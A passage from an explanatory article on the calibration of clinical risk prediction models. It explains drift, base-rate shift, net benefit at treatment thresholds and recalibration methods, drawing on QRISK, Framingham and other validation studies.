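Gulati and colleagues asked clinical experts, who did not know the outcome rates, to judge how closely each trial's patients resembled those in a model's development data. Models had a better median AUC (0.67 compared with 0.60) and median calibration slope (0.69 compared with 0.58) in closely related trials than in the others. But the average calibration error, as a share of the outcome rate, did not differ significantly between the two groups of trials. Patients who seem similar to those in the development data can still have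 a different overall level of risk.

Similar outcome rates were a better guide in a study of liver surgery. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used data from six hospitals in the United States, Europe and Japan. The models predicted whether cancer would return after surgery for bowel cancer that had spread to the liver. The researchers tested models from one hospital on patients from another, and compared the ICI with the difference in outcome rates between the two hospitals.

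Calibration tended to be worse when the difference in outcome rates was larger. The rank correlation between the two was 0.80 for patients who had surgery alone and 0.74 for those who also had chemotherapy (1 would mean that the orderings matched exactly). A measure that compared patients' characteristics as well as their outcomes did no better, with correlations of 0.61 and 0.74.

This result is partly arithmetic, because the ICI can hardly be smaller than the gap between the average prediction and the observed frequency. But the correlation would have been weak if the measured characteristics had explained why cancer returned more often in some hospitals, because the average predictions would then have risen and fallen with the observed frequencies. The hospitals apparently differed in ways that the models could not take into account. The exact correlations are uncertain because there were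 only six hospitals, and each appeared in many of the comparisons.

### How often researchers report calibration

Many validation studies measure only how well a model ranks patients. Damen and colleagues counted what was available for each of their 112 validations.

| Available from | AUC | O/E ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The published study | 91 | 41 |
| The study's authors, on request | 12 | 19 |
| An estimate from a published table or plot | – | 34 |
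| Not available | 9 | 18 |

Studies reported the AUC in 81% of validations but the O/E ratio in only 37%. About two-thirds of validations had some published information on calibration, counting those with a usable table or plot. These models are among the most thoroughly studied in medicine. According to Van Calster and colleagues, systematic reviews in other fields have also found that researchers assess calibration far less often than discrimination.

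If researchers are more likely to report calibration when it is good, pooled results will make models look better than they are. Van Calster and colleagues raise the related concern that when journals require an external validation in every paper presenting a new model, researchers may report one setting where the model happened to do well. Some then call the model "validated" because its AUC exceeds 0.7 or 0.8, but a model could meet that standard even if it predicted twice the true risk for every patient.

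### Changes over time

A hospital that has validated a model once can't assume that the result will last. Hickey and colleagues (2013) found that the ratio of predicted to observed deaths for EuroSCORE, a heart surgery model, roughly doubled in ten years. The odds of death fell by only about a third, so the change in the death rate alone would have been a poor guide to the drift in calibration.

The rest of the drift came from higher predicted risks, as more patients had riskier characteristics. Van Calster and colleagues note that better care may have made surgeons more willing to operate on such patients. If so, better care would have both lowered the risk for a given patient and changed which patients had surgery.

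Drift also affects machine-learning models. In a 2017 study, Davis and colleagues built models to predict kidney injury using 2003 admissions to United States veterans' hospitals. They used several methods, including logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, and tested the models on admissions up to 2012. The AUCs stayed at around 0.75, but every model increasingly overestimated risk.

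Over those years the share of patients who developed a kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. If the average prediction had stayed at 7.7%, the O/E ratio would have fallen to 0.81. The error may well have been larger, because patients were getting older and more of them had a history of diabetes or cancer, which would tend to raise the predictions. EuroSCORE showed the same pattern, with outcomes improving even as patients' recorded risk factors worsened.

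Small studies need to allow for uncertainty in the original model before attributing an error to drift. *Incremental Predictive Value of Post-Baseline Surgery and the Impact of Temporal Coding*, from October 2026, accounts for this uncertainty. The researchers built a model of death from infection of the heart's lining using data from patients diagnosed from 2008 to 2017, then applied it unchanged to patients diagnosed from 2018 to 2026. To calculate the confidence interval for the O/E ratio, they resampled both groups 2,000 times and refitted the model each time.

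QRISK, the British family of cardiovascular models, has been updated several times. *Development and validation of a new algorithm for improved cardiovascular risk prediction* introduced QR4, built with data from 9.98 million adults and tested on another 6.79 million. QR4 added seven risk factors for both sexes, including chronic lung disease and several cancers, and two more for women. The AUC in women rose only from 0.831 with QRISK3 to 0.835 with QR4. Both datasets came from the United Kingdom, so the results don't show how well the model would perform in a country with a different level of heart disease.

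Parsons (2023) makes a similar distinction for QRISK3. Testing the model on CPRD, a database of British general practice records, shows whether its performance is reproducible among similar patients. It doesn't establish that the model works in a population such as UK Biobank, whose volunteers differ considerably from ordinary patients. Several studies had nevertheless used QRISK3 scores in UK Biobank.

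In October 2026, the health data network OHDSI presented a study that tests versions 1 to 4 of QRISK on health databases in several countries and over time. Because all the versions are tested on the same patients, differences between the versions can't come from differences between the patients. But the newer versions use more recent data and more risk factors, so if a newer version is better calibrated, the comparison alone won't show which of the two helped.

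### Why the cause is hard to identify

Suppose a model predicts 200 heart attacks among 1,000 people, and a later study records 100. A new drug may have halved everyone's risk, or heart attacks may have become rarer for some other reason. The study may have used a narrower definition that excludes half the heart attacks, or it may have missed half of them. The O/E ratio is 0.5 whichever explanation is correct, and if the change affects everyone equally, the calibration curve is also the same.

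Damen and colleagues could not separate these explanations for the cardiovascular models. Treatment is an obvious candidate, because some of the development data dated from the 1970s, before statins became available in 1987. The researchers expected overestimation to be greater in more recent studies, but could not confirm this statistically. The pooled cohort equations also did no better in studies that excluded people already taking preventive drugs. Treatment could still be a cause, because people can start taking drugs during follow-up, and studies rarely recorded this.

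Outcome definitions also changed. The outcome in the 1998 Framingham model includes angina, chest pain caused by poor blood flow to the heart. Half of the model's validations left angina out, so they would have recorded fewer events even if their participants had been exactly like those in the development data.

Missed events alone could produce an O/E ratio of 0.58 only if studies missed 42% of all events, which seems unlikely for heart attacks. A drug that cut risk by a quarter would lower the ratio only to 0.75, even if everyone took it and nobody in the development data had. If studies also missed a fifth of events, the ratio would fall to 0.60. A combination of such problems could therefore produce the whole error, but so could a real difference in risk between populations. Damen and colleagues cite research in which treatment and misclassified events often could not explain all the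 overestimation.

For some diseases, the recorded base rate depends heavily on who makes the diagnosis. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study in which seven expert radiologists looked for pneumonia in the same 100 chest X-rays and all agreed on only 52. A review of models for delirium, a state of sudden confusion, found that researchers had used about ten methods to detect it and had checked patients anywhere from once in total to more than once a day, so the reported incidence varied widely.

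Clinicians can also record predictors differently. Among 2,407 patients with ovarian tumours, the share recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from roughly 0% to 20% between clinicians. Some clinicians asked more thoroughly than others, and they disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy. A model that uses this predictor would give identical groups of patients different average risks if different clinicians examined them.

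A predictor can reflect how a hospital works rather than the patient's condition. Researchers trained a neural network to detect hip fractures on X-rays, and its AUC was 0.78. When they compared patients with and without fractures who were similar in age, pain and other personal characteristics, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the type of scanner and the urgency of the request, it fell to 0.52, barely better than chance. The network had evidently relied on which patients got which scan. At a hospital that uses its scanners differently, it could therefore predict different risks for similar patients with similar fractures.

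A model can also appear to overestimate risk because doctors act on its predictions. If they use it to find high-risk patients and treat them effectively, some of the predicted events won't happen. The predictions may still be right for patients who go without the extra treatment.

Better data can narrow the possible explanations. Comparing average predictions between settings shows how much of a difference in base rate the measured characteristics explain, as it did for the chest pain patients referred for different tests. Using the same outcome definition in both settings rules out differing definitions as an explanation, and recording treatment during follow-up, as Damen and colleagues recommend, lets researchers examine whether treatment contributes. The remaining error will still combine the effects of any unmeasured differences.

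## When miscalibration changes treatment

Doctors often treat patients whose predicted risk is at or above a set level, called the treatment threshold. A wrong prediction changes a patient's treatment only if it puts the patient on the wrong side of that threshold. The same calibration error can therefore be harmful for one treatment but not for another.

### Treatment thresholds and net benefit

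A threshold reflects how the harm of unnecessary treatment compares with the benefit of necessary treatment. Suppose that treating a patient who has the disease brings a benefit B, and treating one who doesn't causes a harm H. For a patient with risk p, the expected gain from treatment is

p × B − (1 − p) × H

This is zero when p/(1 − p) = H/B. A doctor who treats patients at a risk of t or more therefore implicitly weighs H as t/(1 − t) times B. At a threshold of 20%, the odds are 0.20/0.80 = 0.25, so the harm of four unnecessary treatments equals the benefit of one necessary treatment. Van Calster and Vickers (2015), in *Calibration of risk prediction models*, give the example of a doctor who would do no more than five biopsies to find one cancer.

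Net benefit applies this weighting to a group of n patients:

net benefit = (true positives)/n − (false positives)/n × t/(1 − t)

True positives are treated patients who have the disease, and false positives are treated patients who don't. A net benefit of 0.03 is equivalent to treating three sick patients and no healthy ones in every 100 patients.

Treating nobody has a net benefit of 0. Treating everyone has a positive net benefit if the threshold is below the base rate and a negative one if it is above. Neither policy needs a model, so a model with a lower net benefit than either is harmful. A decision curve plots the net benefit of the model and of both policies across a range of thresholds. Riley and colleagues advise researchers to choose that range before the analysis, with clinical experts and patients, because one threshold is unlikely to suit everyone.

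### One error at three thresholds

In the earlier clinic with a 10% base rate, 80 of the 260 patients who tested positive had the disease, as did 20 of the 740 who tested negative. The uncorrected risks were 63.2% after a positive test and 9.7% after a negative one. The corrected risks were 30.8% and 2.7%.

| Threshold | Patients treated, uncorrected risks | Net benefit | Patients treated, corrected risks | Net benefit |
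|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,000 | 0.053 | 260 | 0.071 |
| 20% | 260 | 0.035 | 260 | 0.035 |
| 50% | 260 | −0.10 | 0 | 0 |

At a threshold of 20%, doctors treat everyone with a positive test whether or not the model is corrected. The net benefit is 0.080 − 0.180 × 0.25 = 0.035 either way, even though the uncorrected model predicts more than twice as many cases as occur.

At a treatment threshold of 50%, doctors who use the uncorrected risks still treat the 260 patients with a positive test, 180 of them unnecessarily. An unnecessary treatment now counts for as much harm as a necessary one does benefit, and only 80 of the treatments are necessary, so the clinic would do better without the model.

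At a threshold of 5%, all the uncorrected risks are above the threshold, so doctors treat everyone. Treating the 740 patients with a negative test means treating 20 more people with the disease and 720 without it. At this threshold, 19 unnecessary treatments cancel out the benefit of one necessary treatment, so the 720 cancel out the benefit of about 38. The net loss is equivalent to 18 true positives per 1,000 patients.

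The error changes treatment only when the treatment threshold lies between a patient's correct risk and the predicted one. Those thresholds range from 2.7% to 9.7% for patients with a negative test and from 30.8% to 63.2% for patients with a positive test.

But net benefit doesn't count every harm. At the 20% threshold, patients with a positive test get the right treatment, but their doctor tells them their risk is 63% when it is 31%. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts whether fertility treatment will lead to a live birth. If the model greatly overestimates the chance, it gives couples false hope, however well it ranks them.

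*Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) shows how to check for harm with simple counts. Using a model is better than treating nobody if, among patients with a predicted risk at or above the threshold, the share who have the disease is higher than the threshold. It is better than treating everyone if, among patients with a predicted risk below the threshold, that share is lower than the threshold. In the clinic, 30.8% of patients with a positive test have the disease, which justifies treating them at a threshold of 20% but not at 50%. In a small sample, chance can put the share in either group on the wrong side of the threshold.

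### Which errors cost most

Van Calster and Vickers simulated groups of 500,000 patients with known risks, then distorted the predictions by changing the calibration intercept or slope. The table gives the net benefit for one of their set-ups, with an event rate of 20% and an AUC of 0.76. One faulty model multiplies every patient's odds by 2.7, and the other divides them by 2.7.

| Threshold | Treating everyone | Calibrated model | Model that overestimates | Model that underestimates |
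|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.111 | 0.126 | 0.117 | 0.103 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.077 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| 40% | −0.333 | 0.026 | −0.029 | 0.010 |

Overestimation is harmful at the 40% threshold, where using the model is worse than treating nobody, and underestimation is harmful at the 10% threshold, where it is worse than treating everyone. Van Calster and Vickers found the same pattern throughout: overestimation could be harmful at thresholds above the event rate, and underestimation at thresholds below it.

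When a disease becomes rarer and a model starts to overestimate risk, the danger is greatest for treatments with a high threshold, such as major surgery. When a disease becomes more common and the model starts to underestimate risk, the danger is greatest for decisions with a low threshold, such as whether to order a simple test.

Harm was less common when the threshold was close to the event rate. One reason is that treating everyone and treating nobody both have a net benefit near 0 there, so even a faulty model can do better than both. Even so, both faulty models in the table lose more than a third of the calibrated model's net benefit at the 20% threshold. Miscalibration also mattered less when the AUC was high, probably because fewer patients then have risks near the threshold.

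Predictions that were too extreme could be harmful at treatment thresholds both above and below the event rate, while predictions that were too moderate were never harmful. When predictions are too moderate, a patient whose predicted risk is above a high threshold has an even higher actual risk, so treatment is justified. But doctors miss other patients who need treatment.

Van Calster and Vickers cite a study of men referred for a prostate biopsy, 40.7% of whom had cancer. One model underestimated risk at thresholds below 40.7% and was harmful at some of them, while another overestimated risk at thresholds above 40.7% and was harmful at some of those.

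They also tested a model for men who had received chemotherapy for testicular cancer that had spread. It predicts whether the remaining lymph nodes contain only benign tissue, in which case removing them has no benefit. The model was developed using data from 150 patients in Norway, 52% of whom had only benign tissue. Among 315 patients in Indiana, 27% had only benign tissue, and the model's calibration slope was 0.53.

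In Indiana, the model did worse at thresholds up to 15% than assuming that everyone had only benign tissue. Between 65% and 90%, it did worse than assuming that nobody had only benign tissue. The lower base rate would make the model overestimate risk, which could explain the harm at high thresholds but not at low ones. The harm at low thresholds fits the low slope, which means the smallest predictions can be too small. Recalibration removed both kinds of harm, but the researchers recalibrated and tested the model on the same patients, so the result looks better than it would in new patients.

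### QRISK2 and Framingham in British general practice

A test of two cardiovascular risk models shows how many people a calibration error can move across a treatment threshold. *Predicting the 10 year risk of cardiovascular disease in the United Kingdom* (Collins and Altman, 2012) applied QRISK2 and a version of the American Framingham model to the records of 2,084,445 patients from 364 general practices. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England, had adapted the Framingham model for British use. QRISK2 was well calibrated except in the tenth of patients with the highest predictions. The NICE version of Framingham overestimated men's ten-year risk by about 5 percentage points at every age from 35 to 74.

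The AUCs quoted earlier from Van Calster and colleagues cannot be compared fairly, because the 0.771 for QRISK2 is for men and the 0.776 for Framingham is for women. Collins and Altman originally reported a higher AUC for QRISK2 in both men (0.771 versus 0.750) and women (0.802 versus 0.776). Choosing by AUC would therefore have favoured QRISK2, the better calibrated model, but the small difference in AUC does not show how differently the two models would select patients.

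Doctors then used a threshold of 20%. The table compares the models' results per 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 at that threshold, and also shows QRISK2 at 15%.

| Model and threshold | Men selected | Selected men who had a cardiovascular event |
|---|---|---|
| QRISK2, 20% | 110 | 18 |
| QRISK2, 15% | 191 | 27 |
| Framingham, 20% | 206 | 27 |

(The events appear to be those recorded during follow-up, which had a median of under six years, so they understate the ten-year risk.)

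A 20% threshold with the Framingham model worked much like a 15% threshold with QRISK2, selecting slightly more men and finding the same number of events. The difference between 110 and 206 men therefore came mostly from the general level of the predictions, and only a little from how the models ranked patients.

On the decision curve for men, QRISK2's advantage over the Framingham model at the 20% threshold was equivalent to finding five more cases per 1,000 without any more unnecessary treatment. The Framingham model found more cases at that threshold, but it also led to so many more unnecessary treatments that its net benefit was lower. Collins and Altman concluded that the Framingham model had no clinical benefit at 20% in either sex.

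*Predicting cardiovascular risk in England and Wales*, the 2008 study that introduced QRISK2, reports the observed ten-year risk of patients whom QRISK2 and a modified Framingham score classified differently. The Framingham score put 112,156 patients at or above 20%, but QRISK2 put 41% of them below 20%. The observed risk in that 41% was 16.6%, so about 17 in every 100 would have an event and 83 would not. At a 20% treatment threshold, the harm of 83 unnecessary treatments equals the benefit of about 21 necessary ones, so treating all 100 patients does net harm equal to the benefit of about four necessary treatments. The net harm per patient is small because 16.6% is close to the threshold.

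The Framingham score also gave 11,962 patients a risk below 20% when QRISK2 gave them a risk above 20%, and their observed risk was 23.3%. Lowering every Framingham prediction would have left these patients untreated, so calibration was not the only problem. However, the study may favour QRISK2 because its patients came from the same database as the data used to develop QRISK2.

The comparison no longer describes current practice. NICE stopped recommending the Framingham model in 2010, and *Age and sex specific thresholds for risk stratification of cardiovascular disease* (2024) notes that NICE's 2023 guideline recommends QRISK3.

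### A hypertension model in Norway

*Development of risk models of incident hypertension using machine learning* (Schjerven, Ingeström and colleagues, 2024) separates calibration from ranking more clearly, because it compares a model with a recalibrated version of itself. The study used data on 17,852 people from Norway's HUNT health survey. None had high blood pressure at the start, but 24% had it 11 years later. The models tested include the Framingham hypertension model, which is separate from the Framingham cardiovascular models.

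| Framingham hypertension model | AUC | ICI | Decision curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.786 | 0.115 | Lower throughout, and negative at high thresholds |
| Recalibrated | 0.786 | 0.010 | Close to the best new models |

The original model overestimated risk. Recalibration changed a single parameter and did not change how the model ranked patients, so the whole gain in net benefit came from better calibration. The best machine-learning models, built on the Norwegian data, had an AUC of 0.795, only slightly higher than the original model's.

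The harm the original model would have done in practice is harder to estimate, because doctors have no agreed risk threshold for preventing hypertension. Schjerven and colleagues list earlier studies that used thresholds from 4% to 20%, all below the 24% event rate. At these thresholds, overestimation makes doctors treat too many people but is still no worse than treating everyone. The negative part of the curve may therefore lie at thresholds that doctors would not use.

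### When a poorly calibrated model is good enough

The heart attack model that Riley and colleagues tested overestimated only the higher risks, and they expected treatment thresholds between 5% and 10%. A patient with a predicted risk of 50% and a real risk of 35% would probably get the same care if the prediction were accurate. The model's net benefit was positive at every threshold below 44%.

A badly calibrated model can be more useful than a calibrated one. If a calibrated model's predictions in the clinic with a 10% base rate all lay between 8% and 12%, doctors using it with a 20% threshold would treat nobody, for a net benefit of 0. The uncorrected model has a net benefit of 0.035 at that threshold because it separates patients with positive tests from those with negative tests.

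*Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* argues that even if a model beats both treating everyone and treating nobody, its miscalibration is harmful when recalibration could substantially raise its net benefit. By that standard, both faulty models in the simulation are harmful at the 20% threshold.

Miscalibration matters less when the models being compared share it. *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models* (2011) found that poor calibration in particular groups of patients lowered the models' net benefits but had little effect on the differences between them. A comparison is misleading if only one model is miscalibrated. Van Calster and Vickers warn of this in studies that test a new blood marker by comparing an old model, applied unchanged, with a new model that includes the marker and is fitted to the new data. Only the new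 model is calibrated to those patients, so its better calibration is mistaken for a benefit of the marker.

A hospital with a fixed number of places may only need to rank patients by risk. If it can see only 260 of its 1,000 patients, it will select the 260 who tested positive whether it uses the corrected or uncorrected risks. It still needs calibrated risks to decide how many places to provide, or whether the last patient selected is likely to benefit.

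Ranking also fails if the error differs between groups. In the earlier example of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, a model that ignored sex gave everyone with a positive test the same risk, although the disease was more common in the men. With 380 places, the hospital would have to choose at random among the 640 people with a positive test, and would reach about 190 people with the disease. If it used the correct risk for each sex, it would choose the 380 men with a positive test and reach 240 of them who have the disease.

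## Correcting a model for a new setting

A hospital that finds a model poorly calibrated can often correct its predictions without building a new model. The simplest correction requires only the local base rate. More thorough corrections require local patient records and can fix more kinds of error.

| Method | What the hospital needs | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Base-rate formula | The old and new base rates | Patients with the disease look the same as before, and so do patients without it |
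| New intercept | Local patients' predicted risks and the total number of cases | Every patient's log-odds are wrong by the same amount |
| New intercept and slope | Each local patient's predicted risk and outcome | The predictors keep the same importance relative to each other |
| Refitting | Each local patient's characteristics and outcome | The model has the right predictors in the right form, and there are enough patients |

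Only refitting can change how the model ranks patients. The other methods move predictions up or down, or spread them out, but keep them in the same order.

### When the hospital knows its base rate

The base-rate formula adds logit(new base rate) − logit(old base rate) to every patient's log-odds. A hospital can use it on the first day, as the web application for antibiotic resistance does, but using it assumes that the whole difference in base rates comes from prior-probability shift.

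*A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method* (Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues, 2017) gives two examples of how inaccurate this correction can be. One is a model that predicts whether a prostate cancer is indolent, meaning unlikely to cause harm. Of the 409 hospital patients used to build the model, 20% had indolent cancer, compared with 49% of 278 men in a Rotterdam screening study. The formula would add 1.37 to every man's log-odds, but the calibration intercept was 2.58, so even after the correction, the men's real odds would have been more than three times the predicted odds.

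The other model predicts death within six months of a brain injury. In the development data 24% of patients died, compared with 34% in a later European survey. The formula would have multiplied every patient's predicted odds of death by 1.6. But the calibration intercept in the survey was −0.01, so the predictions were already right on average. The survey patients evidently had worse injuries, and the model's predictors accounted for that.

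The formula would therefore have corrected too little for prostate cancer and too much for brain injury. A hospital cannot detect either error from the base rates alone. It needs at least its patients' predicted risks to see how much of the difference in base rates the model already explains.

### Two ways to correct the intercept

Once a hospital has those predicted risks and a count of its cases, it can add the calibration intercept to every patient's log-odds, which corrects the predicted total. If only the base rate has changed, this gives the same answer as the formula. It also works in some situations where the formula fails. In the earlier clinic with mostly older patients, the fitted intercept would be 0, so the predictions would correctly stay the same. The intercept would also be right in the example of a drug that lowered everyone's odds.

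Some researchers use a shortcut that needs only two percentages:

constant = logit(observed frequency) − logit(average prediction)

In the example where the base rate falls from 30% to 10%, the average prediction is 23.6%, and the shortcut gives −2.20 + 1.18 = −1.02.

| Correction | Constant | Risk after a positive test | Risk after a negative test | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 63.2% | 9.7% | 23.6% |
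| Shortcut | −1.02 | 38.2% | 3.7% | 12.7% |
| Fitted intercept | −1.35 | 30.8% | 2.7% | 10.0% |

The shortcut would be exact if every patient had the same predicted risk. When predictions differ, adding a small constant to everyone's log-odds moves the log-odds of the average by only a fraction of that constant:

fraction = 1 − V/[m × (1 − m)]

Here m is the average prediction and V is the variance of the predictions. In the example, m is 0.236 and V is 0.055, so the fraction starts at 0.69. The fraction is below 1 unless V is 0, so the shortcut corrects too little whether the model overestimates or underestimates. The shortfall is larger for models that separate patients well, because their predictions vary more. Repeating the shortcut on the corrected predictions solves the problem. The predicted total falls from 127 to 105 and then to 101, against 100 actual cases.

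Kigo, Kamau and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of a paediatric Smart triage model*, used the shortcut at two Kenyan hospitals. The model was developed in Uganda and predicts whether a sick child will need admission or referral, or will die soon after arriving. It overestimated risk at both hospitals. The shortcut lowered the log-odds by 1.51 at one and 1.31 at the other, but some overestimation probably remained.

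At the hospital with the larger correction, the calibration slope was 0.72, which a new intercept cannot change. The researchers counted any slope of at least 0.7 as good and did not adjust it. After the correction, the Hosmer-Lemeshow test still gave a P value below 0.01 at this hospital, compared with 0.31 at the other, where the slope was 1.00. The test has faults, but we would expect this pattern if a new intercept was enough at only one of the hospitals.

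Kigo and colleagues then changed the treatment thresholds. The model originally classed children with a risk of 40% or more as emergencies. At the hospital with the slope of 0.72, the correction turned a prediction of 40% into about 13%, and the researchers lowered the threshold to 13%. The number of children classed as emergencies fell only from 463 to 458. Lowering the threshold is reasonable if the hospital only wants to decide whom to see first. But if the 40% had come from weighing harms against benefits, lowering it would have cancelled out the benefit of recalibration.

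Cox models have no intercept, so researchers re-estimate the underlying event rate instead. Kastrati, Marques Vidal and colleagues (2024) did this in *Development and External Validation of a Home-based Risk Prediction Model* when they applied a Swiss model of the timing of menopause to Dutch women.

### Estimating the base rate without outcomes

A hospital may not know its base rate, for example because outcomes take years to appear. If only the base rate has changed, it can work out the new one from the share of patients who test positive:

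share positive = sensitivity × b′ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − b′)

If a test has 80% sensitivity and specificity, and 26% of patients test positive, then the disease frequency in the new setting, b′, satisfies 0.26 = 0.8b′ + 0.2(1 − b′), so b′ = 0.06/0.6 = 10%, which is correct.

Saerens and colleagues describe this as the standard method. Their own iterative method, described earlier, gives the same answer for a single yes-or-no test. For a model with many possible predictions, the iterative method uses every predicted risk instead of only the share of them above a cut-off.

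Estimating the base rate without outcomes is less precise than counting cases. In this example, a hospital would need about six times as many patients to get the same precision. With 1,000 patients and no outcomes, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 5% to 15%.

The larger problem is that the calculation relies on the old sensitivity and specificity. Suppose the real base rate is 10%, but sensitivity has fallen to 60%. Now 60 + 180 = 240 of the 1,000 patients test positive, and the calculation gives a base rate of 6.7%. If specificity has fallen to 75% instead, 305 patients test positive and the estimate is 17.5%. Specificity matters more here because nine in ten patients don't have the disease. Sometimes the error is obvious, as when specificity has risen to 90% and the estimated base rate is −5%, but more often the estimate is believable.

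Covariate shift can cause even larger errors. In the earlier age example, half the patients in the original clinic were older and the base rate was 15%. If 60% of the patients in a new clinic are older, the real base rate is 17% and the model needs no correction. But the method treats the extra older patients as a sign of more disease and estimates a base rate of about 40%. Using that figure in the formula would raise a younger patient's predicted risk from 5% to 17% and an older patient's from 25% to 56%.

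The iterative method is somewhat more robust. *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (2017) proves that it also finds the right base rate when the mix of characteristics changes but the likelihood ratios don't, as in the earlier example of unclear test results. If half of all patients get an unclear result, only 13% test positive, and the standard calculation gives an impossible base rate of −12%. The iterative method still gives 10%, because it treats an unclear result as no evidence either way.

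Saerens and colleagues tested both methods on three medical data sets. They trained neural networks on 50 cases of each outcome, then discarded cases from the remaining data until the rarer outcome made up 20%.

| Data set | Base rate estimated by the iterative method | Base rate estimated by the standard method | Correct classifications without correction | After the iterative method | Using the true base rate |
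|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 24.8% | 31.3% | 67.4% | 76.3% | 78.3% |
| Breast cancer | 18.0% | 26.2% | 91.3% | 92.0% | 92.6% |
| Liver disorders | 24.6% | 21.5% | 68.0% | 75.7% | 79.1% |

Most of the possible gain in accuracy required no new outcome data. But the researchers had created the shift by discarding cases according to outcome, so sensitivity and specificity stayed the same apart from chance. Saerens and colleagues also offer a statistical test of whether the base rate has changed. The test also assumes that sensitivity and specificity are unchanged, so it could wrongly indicate a higher base rate when the new patients are older.

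*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) reports that both approaches are still considered state of the art, but that the iterative method is guaranteed to find the true base rate only if the model is fully calibrated. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) shows that temperature scaling, a popular form of recalibration that divides all of a model's scores by the same number, can leave average predictions that differ from the true frequencies even in data from the original source. Such an error would directly distort the estimated base rate.

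### Correcting the slope or refitting the model

If the predictions are also too extreme or too moderate, a hospital can multiply every patient's log-odds by the calibration slope and add the constant estimated with it. In imaginary clinic D, this changes predictions of 10% and 40% to the observed frequencies of 8% and 16%.

Perry, Vandenberghe and colleagues (2022), in *The psychosis metabolic risk calculator (PsyMetRiC) for young people with psychosis*, used this method on a British model that predicts metabolic syndrome, a combination of problems such as obesity and high blood sugar. They tested the model on 558 patients in Switzerland, 19% of whom developed the syndrome, and 466 in Spain, 14% of whom did. Recalibration improved the calibration curves and the net benefit at both sites. But with samples of this size, the expected standard error of the calibration slope was about 0.15, so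 a slope of 0.8 could easily have differed from 1 by chance.

A new slope strengthens or weakens all the predictors together, so it can't correct an error in just one of them. For example, the coronary model tested in Innsbruck gave too much weight to chest pain as doctors there recorded it. Applying the slope of 0.63 lowers the multiplier for typical pain from 7.4 to 3.5, which is still twice what it should be, and also weakens predictors whose weights may have been right.

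Refitting estimates each coefficient separately. Van Calster and colleagues report that it improved calibration in Innsbruck, where they had 4,888 patients. With fewer patients, refitting can do more harm than good, because it discards the original study's evidence about the predictors and may overfit the local data.

Changing only the intercept can also leave large errors when the predictors are associated differently with the outcome in the new patients. Swaminathan and colleagues describe two dementia models that still underestimated low risks and overestimated high ones after researchers refitted the intercept. The models were developed in younger people, and the association of dementia with weight and cholesterol changes with age.

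### How much updating the data can support

Steyerberg, Borsboom and colleagues (2004), in *Validation and updating of predictive logistic regression models*, compared updating methods on patients from the heart attack trial in several earlier examples. They took a model of death within 30 days from another study, updated it on samples ranging from 200 patients (14 deaths) to 10,000 patients (700 deaths), and tested the updated models on other patients from the trial. Simple updates were preferable to refitting. They recommend refitting only for relatively large samples, and only with each new coefficient shrunk towards its value in the recalibrated model.

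A sample can be too small to estimate even a new intercept reliably. With 14 deaths among 200 patients, the intercept's standard error is about 0.3, so the corrected odds could easily be wrong by a factor of 1.8 in either direction. A hospital with so few deaths would on average do better to keep the original model, unless the model's odds were wrong by more than about a third.

Vergouwe and colleagues propose a way to choose how much to update. It compares the refitted model with simpler versions, using the measure of misfit that Harrell and Lee used:

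1. Compare the refitted model with the original. If it does not fit significantly better, keep the original.
2. Otherwise, compare it with the original plus a new intercept. If it does not fit significantly better, change only the intercept.
3. Otherwise, compare it with the original plus a new intercept and slope. If it does not fit significantly better, use those two changes. If it does, use the refitted model.

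Statisticians call this a closed testing procedure. The fixed order keeps the chance of an unnecessary update close to the chosen 5%, whereas running the tests separately would raise it. In simulations where the original model was correct, the procedure selected an update 5% to 8% of the time.

The table gives the results for the two models described above and for one that predicts serious bacterial infection in feverish children.

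| Model | New patients | Calibration intercept | Calibration slope | Update chosen | AUC, original | AUC, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indolent prostate cancer | 278 | 2.58 | 1.01 | Intercept | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Death after brain injury | 822 | −0.01 | 1.25 | Refitting | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Serious infection in children | 2,019 | −0.18 | 0.96 | Refitting | 0.76 | 0.77 |

For prostate cancer, refitting the model reduced the misfit by 326, but changing only the intercept achieved all but 7.3 of that reduction. The refitted model was also overfitted. Vergouwe and colleagues estimated that its calibration slope would be 0.86 in new patients, or 0.76 if they had refitted it on only the first 100 men.

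In a large sample, the procedure can select refitting even when the benefit is too small to matter to patients, because small differences in coefficients can be statistically significant. It selected refitting for the childhood infection model, although the original was already well calibrated and refitting raised the AUC by only 0.01. In smaller samples drawn from the same children, it usually kept the original model.

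Intercept corrections also produced most of the improvement in calibration when researchers tested 23 models for acute coronary syndrome, which covers heart attacks and unstable angina. They took the models from the Tufts registry and ran 28 validations on patients from five clinical trials. The table gives the median distance between the calibration curve and the diagonal, as a percentage of the outcome rate.

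| Update | Median calibration error |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| Intercept | 16% |
| Intercept and slope | 10% |
| All coefficients | 6% |

Before updating, 32% of the validations showed net harm at a threshold of half the outcome rate, and 25% at twice the outcome rate. After refitting, none showed net harm at the higher threshold, but some harm remained at the lower one when the trial's patients differed substantially from those in the model's development data.

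These results probably overstate the benefit of refitting, because the researchers appear to have updated and tested each model on the same patients, which favours the method that adjusts the most parameters. The result for the intercept is harder to dismiss, because estimating a single constant causes little overfitting in a large trial.

A new intercept would probably also be enough for the model of lung inflammation after radiotherapy mentioned earlier. *External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis* reports a slope of 1.13 alongside the intercept of −1.04. With only 25 cases, though, the right correction could be anywhere from about −1.5 to −0.6.

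### The dispute over reflexive recalibration

These tests show that updating improves calibration in patients a hospital has already seen or in similar patients. Researchers disagree about whether a hospital should update a model before finding out why its predictions were wrong.

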